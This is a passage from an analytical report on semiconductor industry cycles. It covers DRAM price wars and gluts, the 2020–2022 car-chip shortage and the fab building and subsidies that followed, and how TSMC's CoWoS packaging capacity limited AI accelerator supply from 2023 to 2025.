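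By April 2007 contract prices had fallen close to the makers' running costs, and by that summer nearly every maker except Samsung was losing money. Most kept to their investment plans anyway. Qimonda, the German maker, decided that spring to build a new fab in Singapore. Samsung made 31% more DRAM in the second quarter of 2007 than a year earlier, and both Samsung and Elpida were still raising output in the first half of 2008. Powerchip, Elpida and Hynix (now SK hynix) did not announce large cuts until September 2008, about 17 months after prices had fallen close to running costs.

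Then the financial crisis froze demand. The price of one common chip fell from a 2008 high of $2.29 to $0.58 in the last quarter of that year, and some chips sold for less than their materials cost. The industry had lost about $10 billion since the start of 2007, and Taiwanese firms bore 42% of that. In March 2009, the Taiwanese makers were running their 12-inch fabs at only 39% of capacity, while those of Samsung, Hynix, Micron and Elpida were running at 84% on average.

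Qimonda filed for bankruptcy in January 2009. The Japanese government rescued Elpida that year, with state and private lenders providing more than 100 billion yen. Smartphones and cloud computing started a recovery in 2010, but it faded within the year. Makers kept upgrading, from 60-nanometer processes in 2009 to 30-nanometer ones in 2012, while PC sales declined. Elpida failed in February 2012 with debts of $5.6 billion. The rescue had kept a weak producer in an oversupplied market for three more years. Elpida's failure didn't necessarily remove much capacity, since Micron bought the company and its fabs.

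Misjudged demand explains the start of the overbuilding better than a plan to drive rivals out. Makers hoped Windows Vista would increase demand for memory, and high profits and easy credit also encouraged them to build. They had these reasons to build whether or not they wanted to hurt a competitor.

It can't explain what they did after April 2007, when Vista had already disappointed them and prices were near running costs. Some of the continued spending was probably unavoidable, because firms had to pay for half-built fabs and tools they had ordered. Qimonda's decision to start another fab is harder to explain that way, but it fits Lee's view that makers feared falling behind on cost more than a glut.

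That is different from pre-emption, in which a firm builds early so that its rivals won't. Elpida's announcement and Samsung's decision to keep adding DRAM both look like attempts at pre-emption. If so, they failed, because almost nobody backed down for more than a year. Lee's evidence best fits a forecasting mistake that a race to cut costs then prolonged. The financial crisis made the result much worse than the mistake or the race would have done alone.

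### 2016–2019: the first cycle with three makers

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron now made most of the world's DRAM. Prices rose for nine quarters, until 2018, because data centers were buying more servers and putting more memory in each one. Makers reported record profits in the second half of 2018.

The boom ended much as earlier ones had. Patel and colleagues write that makers had responded to high prices by adding capacity and upgrading their processes. The large cloud companies then slowed their purchases while other customers used up their stocks. Prices fell through 2019, but none of the three makers failed.

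### 2022–2023: a crash without a building boom

Demand for PCs and servers rose suddenly during the pandemic, and double and triple ordering made the increase look even larger. Memory makers were still wary after 2019 and put most of their money into upgrades rather than new fabs. Aasholm (2024), in *Oops, we did it again! Memory Companies Investment Strategy*, also finds that they invested much less in new capacity than in the boom that peaked in 2018.

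Demand collapsed in 2022, leaving memory makers with a glut. SK hynix lost 1.7 trillion won in the fourth quarter, its first quarterly loss in ten years. It planned to cut its 2023 investment by more than half while protecting its most valuable technologies, as Kim reported in *SK Hynix Turns to Loss for the First Time in 10 Years* (2023). Samsung's chip division lost 4.58 trillion won in the first quarter of 2023, its first loss in 14 years, according to Asia Economy's *Despite Consecutive Semiconductor Losses... Gartner Predicts 70% Surge in Memory Market Sales* (2023). Samsung joined the other makers in cutting production.

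SK hynix and Samsung's chip division lost a combined 22 trillion won in 2023, according to The Korea Herald, or about $17 billion at the exchange rate in Daum's *Samsung, SK hynix suffer $16 billion loss in chip business* (2023). Samsung accounted for 14.87 trillion won of the loss, according to Daum's *Samsung Electronics’ chip business records losses in Q4*. Its division also designs and makes logic chips, so not all of the loss came from memory. Production cuts helped stabilise prices, and Samsung's DRAM business was profitable again by the fourth quarter.

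Aasholm argues that the cuts in investment went too far. Fabs need steady spending to repair and replace equipment, and he estimates that the three companies' combined capex fell below the amount needed to maintain their existing capacity. He also sees signs that capacity had been shrinking since the third quarter of 2022.

His general argument is plausible, but the details are uncertain. The maintenance level is his own estimate. He also treats Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, as new memory capacity, although Samsung planned it for logic chips. If he counted that spending as memory investment, the real shortfall was larger than he thought. But newer processes need more steps, so a fab that upgrades may process fewer wafers and still produce more bits. A fall in wafer capacity therefore overstates the loss of supply.

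He suggests that companies may have delayed investment while waiting for American subsidies, which became law in August 2022, after the market had turned. This could have mattered to Micron, but it is a weak explanation for Samsung and SK hynix, which make most of their DRAM in South Korea.

### Did consolidation calm the cycle?

The table sets the episodes side by side. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

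| Episode | Price | Investment | How long supply kept growing | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1986 | 256-kilobit chip down 67% in eight months | DRAM capex at American plants up 160% in 1984, down 26% in 1985 | New lines due up to two years after the price break | Intel, Mostek, National Semiconductor, AMD, Motorola |
| 1995–1998 | Down more than 60% | About 50 chip fabs announced in 1995–1996 | Fabs announced in 1996 would have opened in about 1998 | Texas Instruments |
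| 2000–2002 | – | – | – | Toshiba |
| 2006–2012 | One common chip down 75% during 2008 | Most makers kept their plans after losses began in 2007 | Large output cuts 17 months after prices reached running costs | Qimonda, Elpida, most Taiwanese makers |
| 2016–2019 | Nine quarters of increases, then a fall | – | – | None |
| 2022–2023 | – | SK hynix planned to cut 2023 spending by more than half | Samsung joined production cuts about two quarters after SK hynix's first loss | None |

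In the better-documented cases, investment peaked in the same year as prices or later, and some of the new capacity was due to open after the shortage had ended. In almost every bust, demand also fell short of what makers had expected. Aasholm describes a four-year cycle in chips, but memory peaks came about three to eight years apart, so the date of the last peak is a poor guide to the date of the next.

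Hutcheson (2026), in *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry*, doubts that overspending causes these busts. He counts 14 downturns in the chip industry since 1963 and finds that heavy capital spending beforehand was a poor predictor of their severity. In his view, a swing in demand starts the downturn, and the long delay between spending and output makes it severe. He gives no separate result for memory. The 2022–2023 crash supports his view, since it followed a boom in which memory makers had built cautiously. The price war fits less well, because prices had already fallen to running costs more than a year before the financial crisis.

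Consolidation had not made memory profits stable by 2023. Two of the three remaining makers lost more that year than the whole industry had lost in nearly two years of the price war, although the market had also grown a great deal by then. Lee's prediction depended on no new makers entering the market. A Chinese maker, CXMT, had since entered, but it was too small to explain losses on that scale.

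Consolidation probably prevented bankruptcies, and it may have made firms quicker to cut back. In 2007 Samsung expanded while its rivals lost money, but in 2023 it cut production along with them. That could be the restraint Lee expected from an industry with three makers. A simpler explanation is that Samsung was still making a profit in the summer of 2007 but was losing trillions of won in early 2023.

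When companies stop investing within months of a downturn's start, less new capacity is ready when demand returns, and denser chips no longer make up much of the shortfall. The three makers ended 2023 with weakened finances and little expansion under way, and a shortage began less than two years later, in 2025.

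## What was built in response to the 2020–2022 shortage, and when did it arrive?

Memory makers came out of the pandemic with few new fabs, but much of the rest of the chip industry started building many in response to a shortage that cut car production worldwide from late 2020 until 2022. The chips that carmakers lacked were mostly old, cheap designs that few companies wanted to build fabs for. Most of the fabs that companies did start could not open until the shortage had eased.

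### How carmakers lost their place in the queue

When the pandemic closed car plants in early 2020, carmakers sharply cut their chip orders. People working and studying at home were buying laptops and games consoles, so electronics makers ordered more chips. Carmakers began ordering again in the third quarter. By then, according to Digitimes Research, smartphone makers had booked much of the capacity at the foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs.

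Dziczek (2022) gives monthly figures for American car production in *Why the automotive chip crisis isn't over (yet)*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Plants returned to their 2019 output in July 2020 and maintained it until October. Production fell again in November and mostly stayed below the 2019 level until August 2022. The shortage took several months to reach the plants, which makes sense, since a chip can take six months to make.

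Dziczek considers the cancelled-orders explanation accurate but incomplete. The number of chips in an average vehicle doubled between 2017 and 2021, growing about 19% a year, so carmakers would soon have needed more than their old share of capacity. They bought only 8.6% of the world's chips in 2021. They were the largest customers for analog chips but had little power to regain capacity in some other parts of the market.

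Kleinhans and Hess report that some Chinese companies also began hoarding chips after the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, because they feared similar restrictions. A series of disruptions followed: unusually cold weather hit Texas in early 2021, Taiwan had a drought, and an important supplier of car chips in Japan had a fire. A fab can lose up to 12 weeks of production in a single power cut, because wafers spend that long there.

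Fabs had almost no spare capacity to make up the losses. Average utilisation was already 95% in the third quarter of 2020, when the shortage first appeared. TSMC's chief executive said in spring 2021 that its fabs had been running at over 100% for a year.

In September 2021 the US government asked chipmakers and their customers about the shortage, and more than 150 replied, including nearly every major chipmaker. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reported that median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was up to 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. For the chips they found hardest to get, the median buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' worth to less than five. A buyer with five days' stock has to stop production if its supplier closes for two or three weeks, as some suppliers did during local lockdowns.

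### Why high prices did not bring new fabs for old chips

Buyers told the department that the main bottleneck was wafer production. The scarce chips included microcontrollers, small processors that run things like engine controls, made at nodes from 40 to 250 nanometers. Some of the scarce analog chips came from 800-nanometer lines. Leading-edge fabs were then making chips at 5 nanometers.

Dziczek cites an estimate that 95% of the chips in an ordinary petrol car are mature chips. She also cites analysts who put the growth of mature capacity at 2% a year, compared with more than 10% for the whole industry. She attributes the slow growth to low returns, as most of these chips are cheap, even if specialised.

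In 2021 Counterpoint Research found that some chip designers were paying 30 to 40% more for certain products at foundries that use 8-inch wafers, the size used for much mature production. Such an increase may not be enough to justify building a new fab. In an invented example, an old fab that has already paid for its equipment spends $300 to process a wafer and sells it for $500. A new fab has the same running costs but needs another $400 per wafer to pay for the plant, so it has to charge $700 to break even. If the market price rises 35% to $675, the old fab's profit per wafer goes up by almost 90%, but a new fab would still lose money. Even at $750, building would make sense only if the owner expected the price to stay high for years.

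Chipmakers added 8-inch capacity slowly. SEMI's *Global 200mm Fab Capacity on Pace to Record Growth* (2021) expected this capacity to rise by 17% between 2020 and 2024, or about 4% a year. TrendForce's *2022 a Focus for 12-inch Capacity Expansion* (2022) says that expanding 8-inch capacity was not cost-effective. Foundries instead helped customers move some chips, such as those that manage a device's power supply, from 8-inch lines to newer processes on 12-inch wafers.

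Switching suppliers was harder for carmakers. A car chip has to survive temperatures from –40°C to 150°C, and the car may stay on the road for more than a decade. According to Dziczek, approving a new supplier is costly and can take months, and the buyer has to repeat the process for every product and manufacturing site.

### How many of the orders were real?

Chipmakers also had reason to doubt that the demand would last, because some customers were ordering more than they needed. Verdict reports that Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, checked the company's data and found more chips going to customers than were coming out in products such as smartphones. He concluded that somebody in the supply chain was stockpiling, and TSMC redirected chips to the customers it thought really needed them. Liu had an interest in blaming hoarders for a shortage that others blamed on chipmakers, but few people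 were better placed to make that comparison.

The head of Siltronic, which makes silicon wafers, similarly told analysts that customers were probably ordering more than they needed because his company could not meet their full demand. Quartz, which collected such remarks, also quotes a finance chief whose customers had "doubled-, tripled-up on orders". His company makes mechanical parts, so his remark shows how common over-ordering had become but is weak evidence about chip orders in particular.

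Stacy Rasgon, a semiconductor analyst at Bernstein, wrote in September 2021 that carmakers were ordering far more chips than they appeared to need. But he told Straight Arrow News that nobody knew how many of the orders were real.

One sign of inflated orders is that chip sales grow much faster than sales of finished products. Kleinhans and Hess cite a forecast that chipmakers would sell 21% more chips in 2021 than in 2020, while Digitimes Research expected smartphone shipments to grow by 4.7%. The gap suggests inflated orders, but it may also reflect the growing number of chips in each device.

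Growth in the number of chips per car may fully explain how carmakers could use a record supply of chips while building fewer cars. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, sales of car chips beat their 2018 record in every month from September 2020 to November 2021, even though carmakers were short of chips for most of that time. American car production in 2021 was about 20% below its average for the five years before the pandemic. But if the number of chips per car was growing by 19% a year, each car needed about 68% more chips than in 2018. Building 20% fewer cars would then take about 35% more chips, so carmakers could have used the record supply without hoarding any.

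Liu's finding of hoarding and the Commerce Department's finding that buyers had five days' stock can both be right, because the department's figure covers only the chips that were hardest to get. A carmaker that is missing one chip out of a thousand can't finish the car, so the other 999 pile up. The same company can therefore run out of one part while holding far too much of the rest. ForexLive (2022) reported that the department had found no evidence of hoarding, but the department's own summary does not say this.

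In the first quarter of 2022, companies that assemble electronics for other brands held their largest first-quarter stocks on record, according to an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies cited in *Computer chips face toilet paper hoarding moment as shortage turns to glut* (2022), a Reuters report carried by The Hindu. The previous record dated from just before the dot-com crash. This is good evidence that customers had bought more than they were using, but it does not show how much of the excess they had ordered deliberately and how much was unused because another part was missing.

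### Where the money went

Chipmakers invested despite their doubts. *Semi Capex on Pace for 34% Growth in 2021* (2021), from the research firm IC Insights, put the industry's capital spending at $152.0 billion in 2021, up from $113.1 billion in 2020. In August 2022, the firm's *Semi Capex On Pace For 21% Growth to $185.5B This Year* (2022) forecast spending of $185.5 billion for 2022, 64% above the 2020 level. That would be the third straight year of growth above 10%, the first such run since 1993–1995, just before the memory glut of 1996.

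The 2022 figure was a forecast, and IC Insights had already lowered it because several memory makers were cutting their budgets. Sales of chipmaking equipment are a more reliable measure of what companies bought. They rose by 44% in 2021, from $71.2 billion to $102.6 billion (SEMI, 2022). In 2022 they rose by only 5%, to $107.6 billion (SEMI, 2023), although SEMI (2022) had still expected $117.5 billion in July of that year. Most of the surge therefore came in 2021, when the shortage was at its worst, and growth had nearly stopped by the end of 2022.

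Much of the money went to leading-edge chips. IC Insights said foundries would account for over a third of capital spending in 2021 and highlighted their new fabs for 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer processes. For 2022, SEMI expected foundries to buy 46% of fab equipment and memory makers 37%. That left 17% for everyone else, including companies that make microcontrollers and analog chips in their own fabs.

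Foundries also added a lot of capacity for mature chips, measured in wafers. TrendForce estimated that total foundry capacity would grow by 14% in 2022 and that about 65% of the new 12-inch capacity would be for mature nodes. According to SEMI, TSMC was doubling its 28-nanometer capacity at a fab in China. Leading-edge capacity costs far more per wafer, so a company can spend most of its budget on leading-edge fabs and still add more wafer capacity at mature nodes.

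TrendForce's figures are hard to reconcile with the 2% growth in mature capacity that Dziczek cites. Part of the difference is probably that TrendForce counts only foundries. It notes that companies with their own fabs had been expanding cautiously and sending more work to foundries. It also treats every node from 28 nanometers upwards as mature, and foundries were adding the most capacity at 28 nanometers. The Commerce Department's list of scarce microcontrollers and analog chips, however, begins at 40 nanometers. Customers had to redesign those chips before they could be made on the new 28-nanometer lines, so some of this capacity was of little immediate help to carmakers.

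### What ended the shortage?

Reuters reported that demand for consumer electronics fell over about three weeks between late May and June 2022, as inflation, the war in Ukraine and a new lockdown in China discouraged people from buying phones and computers. PC shipments in the second quarter were 12.6% lower than a year earlier, and Fortune (2022) reported that companies were using up their stockpiles instead of ordering more chips. Because final sales and stocks were falling together, it is difficult to say how much of the drop in chip orders came from earlier double ordering.

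Delivery lead times began to fall at about the same time. In the best-known series, from the financial firm Susquehanna, the average was 12.7 weeks in October 2019, according to TechSpot. It rose from 13.6 weeks in May 2020 to 27.1 in May 2022, according to fDi Intelligence, which mistakenly prints the figures as days. Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Shrank in August, But Some Shortages Drag On* (2022) reported that it was still 26.8 weeks in August. In October it fell by six days to 25.5 weeks, which Transport Topics' *Chip Delivery Times Shrank Rapidly in October as Supply Crunch Subsides* called the biggest monthly drop since 2016.

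Christopher Rolland, the Susquehanna analyst who compiled the figures, said lead times fell mainly because demand had weakened and partly because supply had grown. Lead times in October were still about twice the 10 to 14 weeks he considered healthy.

A second series suggests that supply may have helped shorten waits earlier. Bain & Company's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner* uses LevaData figures in which the average wait peaked at 36 weeks in January 2022, about four months before consumer demand collapsed, and had fallen to 27 weeks a year later. But the two series cover different sets of chips, so a gap of a few months between them is weak evidence.

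Supply had grown. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that fabs would add more than 20% to their wafer capacity between January 2020 and January 2022, with three-quarters of that increase in place by October 2021. SEMI's estimates were lower. It expected 12-inch capacity to grow by 8% in each of 2021 and 2022, and 8-inch capacity by 4 to 5%. Even this slower growth would add more output than running existing fabs harder could, because the Commerce Department says fabs were already running above 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020. Going from 90% to 95% raises a fab's output by less than 6%.

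Little of this growth can have come from new fabs that companies built because of the shortage. At the average pace in VerWey's data, a fab that opened in January 2022 would have broken ground in about February 2020, before the shortage began. The extra capacity must have come mostly from projects already under way and new tools in existing plants.

The fabs that companies started building during the shortage arrived much later. SEMI counted 29 fabs that would begin construction in 2021 or 2022 and together could eventually process up to 2.6 million wafers a month (in 8-inch equivalents). Companies would not start installing equipment in many of those begun in 2021 until 2023. In October 2022, when lead times were already falling, SEMI (2022) expected the new fabs of Intel, Samsung, TSMC and others to ramp up production in 2024 or 2025.

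| Response | When it added output | State of the shortage at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing fabs harder | Mostly in 2020 | Just beginning, with fabs close to full by the third quarter |
| Tools added to existing plants, and fabs started before the shortage | 2020 to 2022 | Lead times still rising until early or mid-2022 |
| New fabs started in 2021 and 2022 | Planned for 2024 or 2025 in the main | Over for consumer chips since mid-2022 |

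Weaker demand therefore ended the shortage of chips for phones and computers, and new fabs played almost no part. Extra capacity had kept the shortage from being worse, but the backlog of orders still grew for two years.

Demand for car chips, however, stayed strong, and in September 2022 Bloomberg still reported long waits for microcontrollers and power-management chips. But falling demand for phones freed capacity to make car chips. One chip executive told Reuters that his factory was converting production lines from radio chips for handsets to power-management chips for cars. This added supply for carmakers faster than a new fab could have.

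### The capacity that arrived afterwards

Forecasts fell quickly once demand declined. In July 2022, SEMI forecast equipment sales of $120.8 billion for 2023. By December, SEMI (2022) expected $91.2 billion, about a quarter less. TrendForce reported that the revenue of the ten largest foundries fell by nearly 20% in the first quarter of 2023.

Mature lines still had spare capacity in 2025. According to TrendForce, the ten largest foundries ran their 8-inch lines at around 80% of capacity on average that year. A fab needs about that level of utilisation to be profitable, so the average 8-inch line was close to breaking even and the weaker ones were presumably losing money. TrendForce still expected total mature capacity to grow by another 6% in 2025, led by Chinese foundries.

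China's expansion did not depend on the shortage. American export restrictions had given Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips but did not stop them from building fabs for older nodes. TrendForce said in 2022 that Chinese foundries were expanding to make the country more self-sufficient in these chips. China was the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment in 2021 and 2022, buying $29.6 billion and $28.3 billion worth, according to Circuits Assembly. In 2026 its foundries account for nearly 70% of the new 12-inch mature capacity.

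The mature-node glut differs from the memory gluts of earlier decades. Memory makers overbuilt because they expected high prices to last, and losses eventually made them stop. A foundry that expands to free its country from imports has less reason to stop when prices fall, so its rivals elsewhere may have to cut back instead.

TSMC and Samsung began reducing their 8-inch capacity in the second half of 2025. TSMC also plans to cut 12-inch mature capacity, which TrendForce expects to take one to three years because customers need time to find and approve another foundry. The glut was one motive for the cuts, but TSMC can also use the space for leading-edge chips that earn more.

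Demand for mature chips then picked up from an unexpected source, AI servers, which need large numbers of power-management chips. Many of these are made on 8-inch lines. TrendForce puts 8-inch utilisation at nearly 90% in 2026, and foundries have raised prices. The closures explain only part of the rise in utilisation. If capacity shrank by 5% while output stayed the same, utilisation would rise only from 80% to 84%. The market for mature chips is tightening again, six years after carmakers ran short of them and about one year after foundries had too much capacity.

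### Announced fabs and finished fabs

Companies announced 39 new fabs in 2021, by the Semiconductor Industry Association's count, and more than a dozen were under construction by early 2022. SEMI's figure of 29 construction starts covers both 2021 and 2022. The two organisations may define a fab differently, but companies evidently announced many more fabs than they had started building.

The most prominent projects were in the United States and Germany. Dziczek describes a $12 billion TSMC plant near Phoenix, on a site with room for up to six factories, and a $20 billion Intel investment in Ohio. Samsung planned a leading-edge fab in Taylor, Texas. The TSMC and Samsung plants were for advanced processes, so they would have done little for carmakers even if they had opened immediately. TSMC does not expect volume production at its second Arizona fab until the second half of 2027, five years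 after consumer demand fell.

Intel's project in Magdeburg went worst. The plan was to build two fabs for more than €30 billion, which made it the largest semiconductor project in Europe. According to heise online's *European chip production*, Intel suspended the project because of its own economic problems, and by spring 2025 it was doubtful whether construction would ever begin.

The abandoned €30 billion project in Magdeburg does not show that most of the new fabs failed. A cancellation that large gets more attention than an extension to an existing plant that opens on schedule. The projects that depended most on subsidies were also in places where companies had recently built less and where construction takes longer, so they probably went worse than the industry's average project.

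### What the chips acts changed

Governments responded to the shortage with subsidies. The American CHIPS Act became law in August 2022 with $52 billion for chip manufacturing. The European Union presented its Chips Act in February 2022, but the regulation did not take effect until September 2023. Consumer demand had collapsed before either law was in force. Dziczek estimated that new capacity could take three to five years to come online, so a project begun when the American act passed would have been ready between 2025 and 2027.

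The sums were also modest by the industry's standards. The American $52 billion, which was to cover several years, equals 28% of what IC Insights expected chipmakers to invest in 2022 alone. The European plan came to at least €86 billion by 2030, but half was supposed to come from private investors, and the European Commission controlled only about €4.5 billion.

The acts had aims besides speed. A 2021 White House review had called for a more secure and resilient supply chain, with more production in the United States and allied countries. Supporters of the acts can reasonably say that subsidies should be judged by where fabs are built and how well supply would survive a war or an earthquake in Taiwan.

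Investment did begin to shift toward North America and Europe in 2022, when equipment sales rose by 38% and 93% respectively. Together the two regions bought $5.9 billion more equipment than the year before, while worldwide sales grew by only $5.0 billion. But little or none of this increase can have come from grants under the two acts, since one was only months old by the end of the year and the other was not yet in force. Companies may have bought equipment because they expected subsidies, or because they wanted to spread their fabs across more countries anyway. The figures don't fit well with Aasholm's suggestion that firms were holding back until the American money arrived, although his argument was specifically about memory makers.

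The longer-term effect on where chips are made looks small. *The EU's strategy for microchips* (European Court of Auditors, 2025) includes a forecast by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association for 2020 to 2030. In it, the American share of world chip capacity rises from 12% to 13%, the European share from 7% to 8%, and the Chinese share from 18% to 22%. Because world capacity is growing, a country has to build a good deal just to keep its share. European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but Europe's share still fell.

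It is harder to say whether the acts increased the world's total capacity. A grant adds to supply if it pays for a fab that nobody would otherwise have built. If it persuades TSMC to build in Arizona instead of Taiwan, the world gets the same fab almost a year and a half later, according to figures from Exyte and VerWey.

The European auditors could not determine how far state aid had contributed to the Commission's goals, because the Commission did not know. It had listed 13 expected projects for fabs new to Europe, with €26 billion in state aid and €60 billion in private investment, but only four had approval. The auditors found the uptake slow and thought the EU very unlikely to reach its target of 20% of the world market by 2030. The Commission's own forecast was 11.7%, and heise online pointed out that losing the Intel plants would lower it further. Agence Europe's *EU will not be able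 to produce 20% of world semiconductors* reported the Commission's reply that it had already committed 85% of its chips budget, but that figure does not measure finished fabs or chip output.

The case for resilience also has a weakness, because the chips that Europe lacked during the pandemic were mostly not leading-edge. The 43 companies that answered a Commission survey in 2022 expected most of their demand over the next two years to be for chips of 65 to 90 nanometers. The EU's target was for cutting-edge chips, which it defined as those below 5 nanometers, although European plants could make nothing below 22 nanometers in 2020. The European act allows aid for mature fabs if they are innovative in some way, and the American act reserved $2 billion for mature chips. But Dziczek expected companies that built in the United States to prefer advanced processes, which bring in more revenue.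 A subsidised advanced fab makes a country less dependent on Taiwan for processors, but it would not have kept that country's car plants running in 2021.

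## How did the supply of AI accelerators grow from 2023 to 2025?

In early 2023 foundries had idle lines because people were buying fewer phones and computers. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, cloud companies and AI developers soon wanted more AI accelerators than Nvidia could deliver. Nvidia's revenue from data-center processors rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data.

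Fabs started in response to demand for AI accelerators would have opened too late to add much supply before 2025, so most of the increase had to come from plants that already existed or were under construction. Packaging was the stage of production that limited the increase.

### Packaging ran out first

TSMC's CoWoS process mounts an accelerator's processor and its HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging cannot place connections close enough together for a modern AI chip.

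In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that the industry was short of CoWoS capacity, not AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC* quotes him as saying that TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and that its expansion should end the shortage in a year and a half. Demand for CoWoS had suddenly tripled, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023).

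AI chip designers are almost the only users of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology, so they could not get more of it by outbidding phone makers. By late 2024 the four largest American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) were taking nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Epoch AI finds that the shortage lasted into early 2025 and eased as TSMC expanded capacity during the rest of that year.

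Liu had in effect predicted that the shortage would ease around March 2025, which was close. But TSMC had to build far more capacity than he probably expected. Press reports put its CoWoS capacity at 8,000 wafers a month in mid-2023 and 11,000 by the end of the year. If that capacity met 80% of demand, customers wanted 10,000 to 14,000 wafers a month. TSMC probably reached that level around the end of 2023. By March 2025 it could process about 45,000 a month, and customers were only beginning to get enough.

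### What forecasters expected

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so all the monthly figures are estimates by journalists and analysts. The table compares forecasts with later estimates, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data takes from SemiWiki, TrendForce and DigiTimes. These later estimates are the closest available substitute for actual capacity, which nobody outside TSMC has measured.

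The earliest forecasts come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities*, which described its information as unofficial. TSMC gave growth rates instead of monthly capacity, according to Shilov's *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (2024) and TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024). The last forecast is from TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025).

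| Date | Whose figure | Forecast (wafers a month) | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Press (Tom's Hardware) | 11,000 at the end of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| Mid-2023 | Press (Tom's Hardware) | 14,500–16,600 at the end of 2024, or 20,000 by another rumour | 35,000–40,000 |
| May 2024 | TSMC (Shilov) | More than four times the 2023 level by the end of 2026 | About seven times (expected) |
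| October 2024 | TSMC (TrendForce) | Doubling in 2024 and again in 2025 | 2.6 times in 2024, 1.9 times in 2025 |
| October 2024 | Press (TrendForce) | 80,000 in 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| October 2024 | Press (TrendForce) | 100,000–120,000 in 2026, possibly 140,000–150,000 | 90,000–110,000 (expected) |
| January 2025 | Press (TrendForce) | 75,000 in 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |

Capacity at the end of 2024 was about twice the most optimistic forecast from 2023. TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) reported that some analysts were even worried that new competitors might cause an oversupply by the middle of 2024.

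By late 2024, press forecasts were somewhat too high. The highest forecast for 2026 is about 45% above the middle of the current range. Forecasters seem to have assumed that the latest growth rate would continue, both when TSMC was expanding slowly and later when it was doubling capacity every year. TSMC's own statements held up better, partly because they were vaguer.

### Why packaging could double in a year

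TSMC more than doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024 by adding about 23,000 wafers a month, because it started from a small base. The world's leading-edge fabs produced about 208,000 wafers a month that year, so doubling their output would have meant adding about nine times as many wafers as TSMC added for CoWoS.

CoWoS packaging also needs less equipment per wafer than chipmaking does. It joins finished chips and builds no transistors, so it doesn't need the most advanced lithography machines. Much of the equipment comes from smaller companies, such as the Taiwanese firms GPTC and Scientech, which make machines for cleaning and etching wafers. In 2023 TSMC pressed its suppliers for almost 30 sets of tools by mid-2024, while a large fab holds about 2,000 individual tools. TSMC announced a packaging plant in the summer of 2023 that would cost $2.9 billion, according to HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly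 Explains Why It Can't Keep Up With NVIDIA's Red Hot*, while its chip plant near Phoenix had a budget of $12 billion.

TSMC also had buildings for the tools. In June 2023 it had opened a packaging plant at Zhunan with more cleanroom space than all its other packaging plants combined. It moved part of InFO, another packaging process, out of its Longtan site to make room for CoWoS, and added equipment in Taichung. Later it bought a factory from the display-panel maker Innolux and converted it. It also outsourced some of the final assembly.

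Jun He, the TSMC vice president in charge of advanced packaging, said that the company had cut the time needed to build a CoWoS plant from three to five years to between one and a half and two. Fabs in Taiwan have taken about as long, at roughly 1.8 years from the start of construction to production. A packaging plant begun in mid-2023 would therefore have opened between the end of 2024 and mid-2025, so the doubling in 2024 must have come mainly from existing buildings. TSMC could expand this quickly because it had space available when demand jumped. Expansion would have taken much longer if its Zhunan plant had still been under construction.

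Growth has since slowed, and the estimates for the end of 2026 are only about 1.4 times those for the end of 2025. By then high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had become the scarcer component.

### How many more accelerators?

Newer accelerators are much more powerful than older ones, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures supply in H100-equivalents rather than number of chips. It divides the peak number of 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. This measure is rough because real performance also depends on memory and on the connections between chips.

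Only Nvidia and Google have estimates for the whole of 2023 to 2025. Adding up the quarterly figures from Epoch AI gives these totals.

| Nvidia and Google combined | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped | 2.3 million | 6.0 million | 4.2 million | 5.3 million |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 1.3 million | 4.1 million | 2.5 million | 7.8 million |

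Total computing power shipped roughly tripled in each comparison, mainly because of more chips in 2024 and more powerful chips in 2025. In 2024 the two companies shipped 2.6 times as many chips as in 2023, and the average chip was about 20% more powerful. In the first nine months of 2025 they shipped 27% more chips than in the same period of 2024, and the average chip was 2.4 times as powerful.

Epoch infers these numbers from revenue and prices. Most of its uncertainty ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable because the company has disclosed some of its shipments.

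AI chips sold since 2022 provided more than 15 million H100-equivalents of computing power by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI later estimated that this total tripled in 2025, with 2.7 times as much new computing power installed as in 2024. These figures include retired chips, but that matters little while most of the stock is less than two years old.

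Growth was fastest in 2023. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions of computing power grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate at which new supply doubles every nine months. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been between generations of Nvidia chips. The total computing power of Nvidia chips in use has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. By that standard, growth since 2024 looks only a little faster than usual.

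### More wafers, a larger share or better chips?

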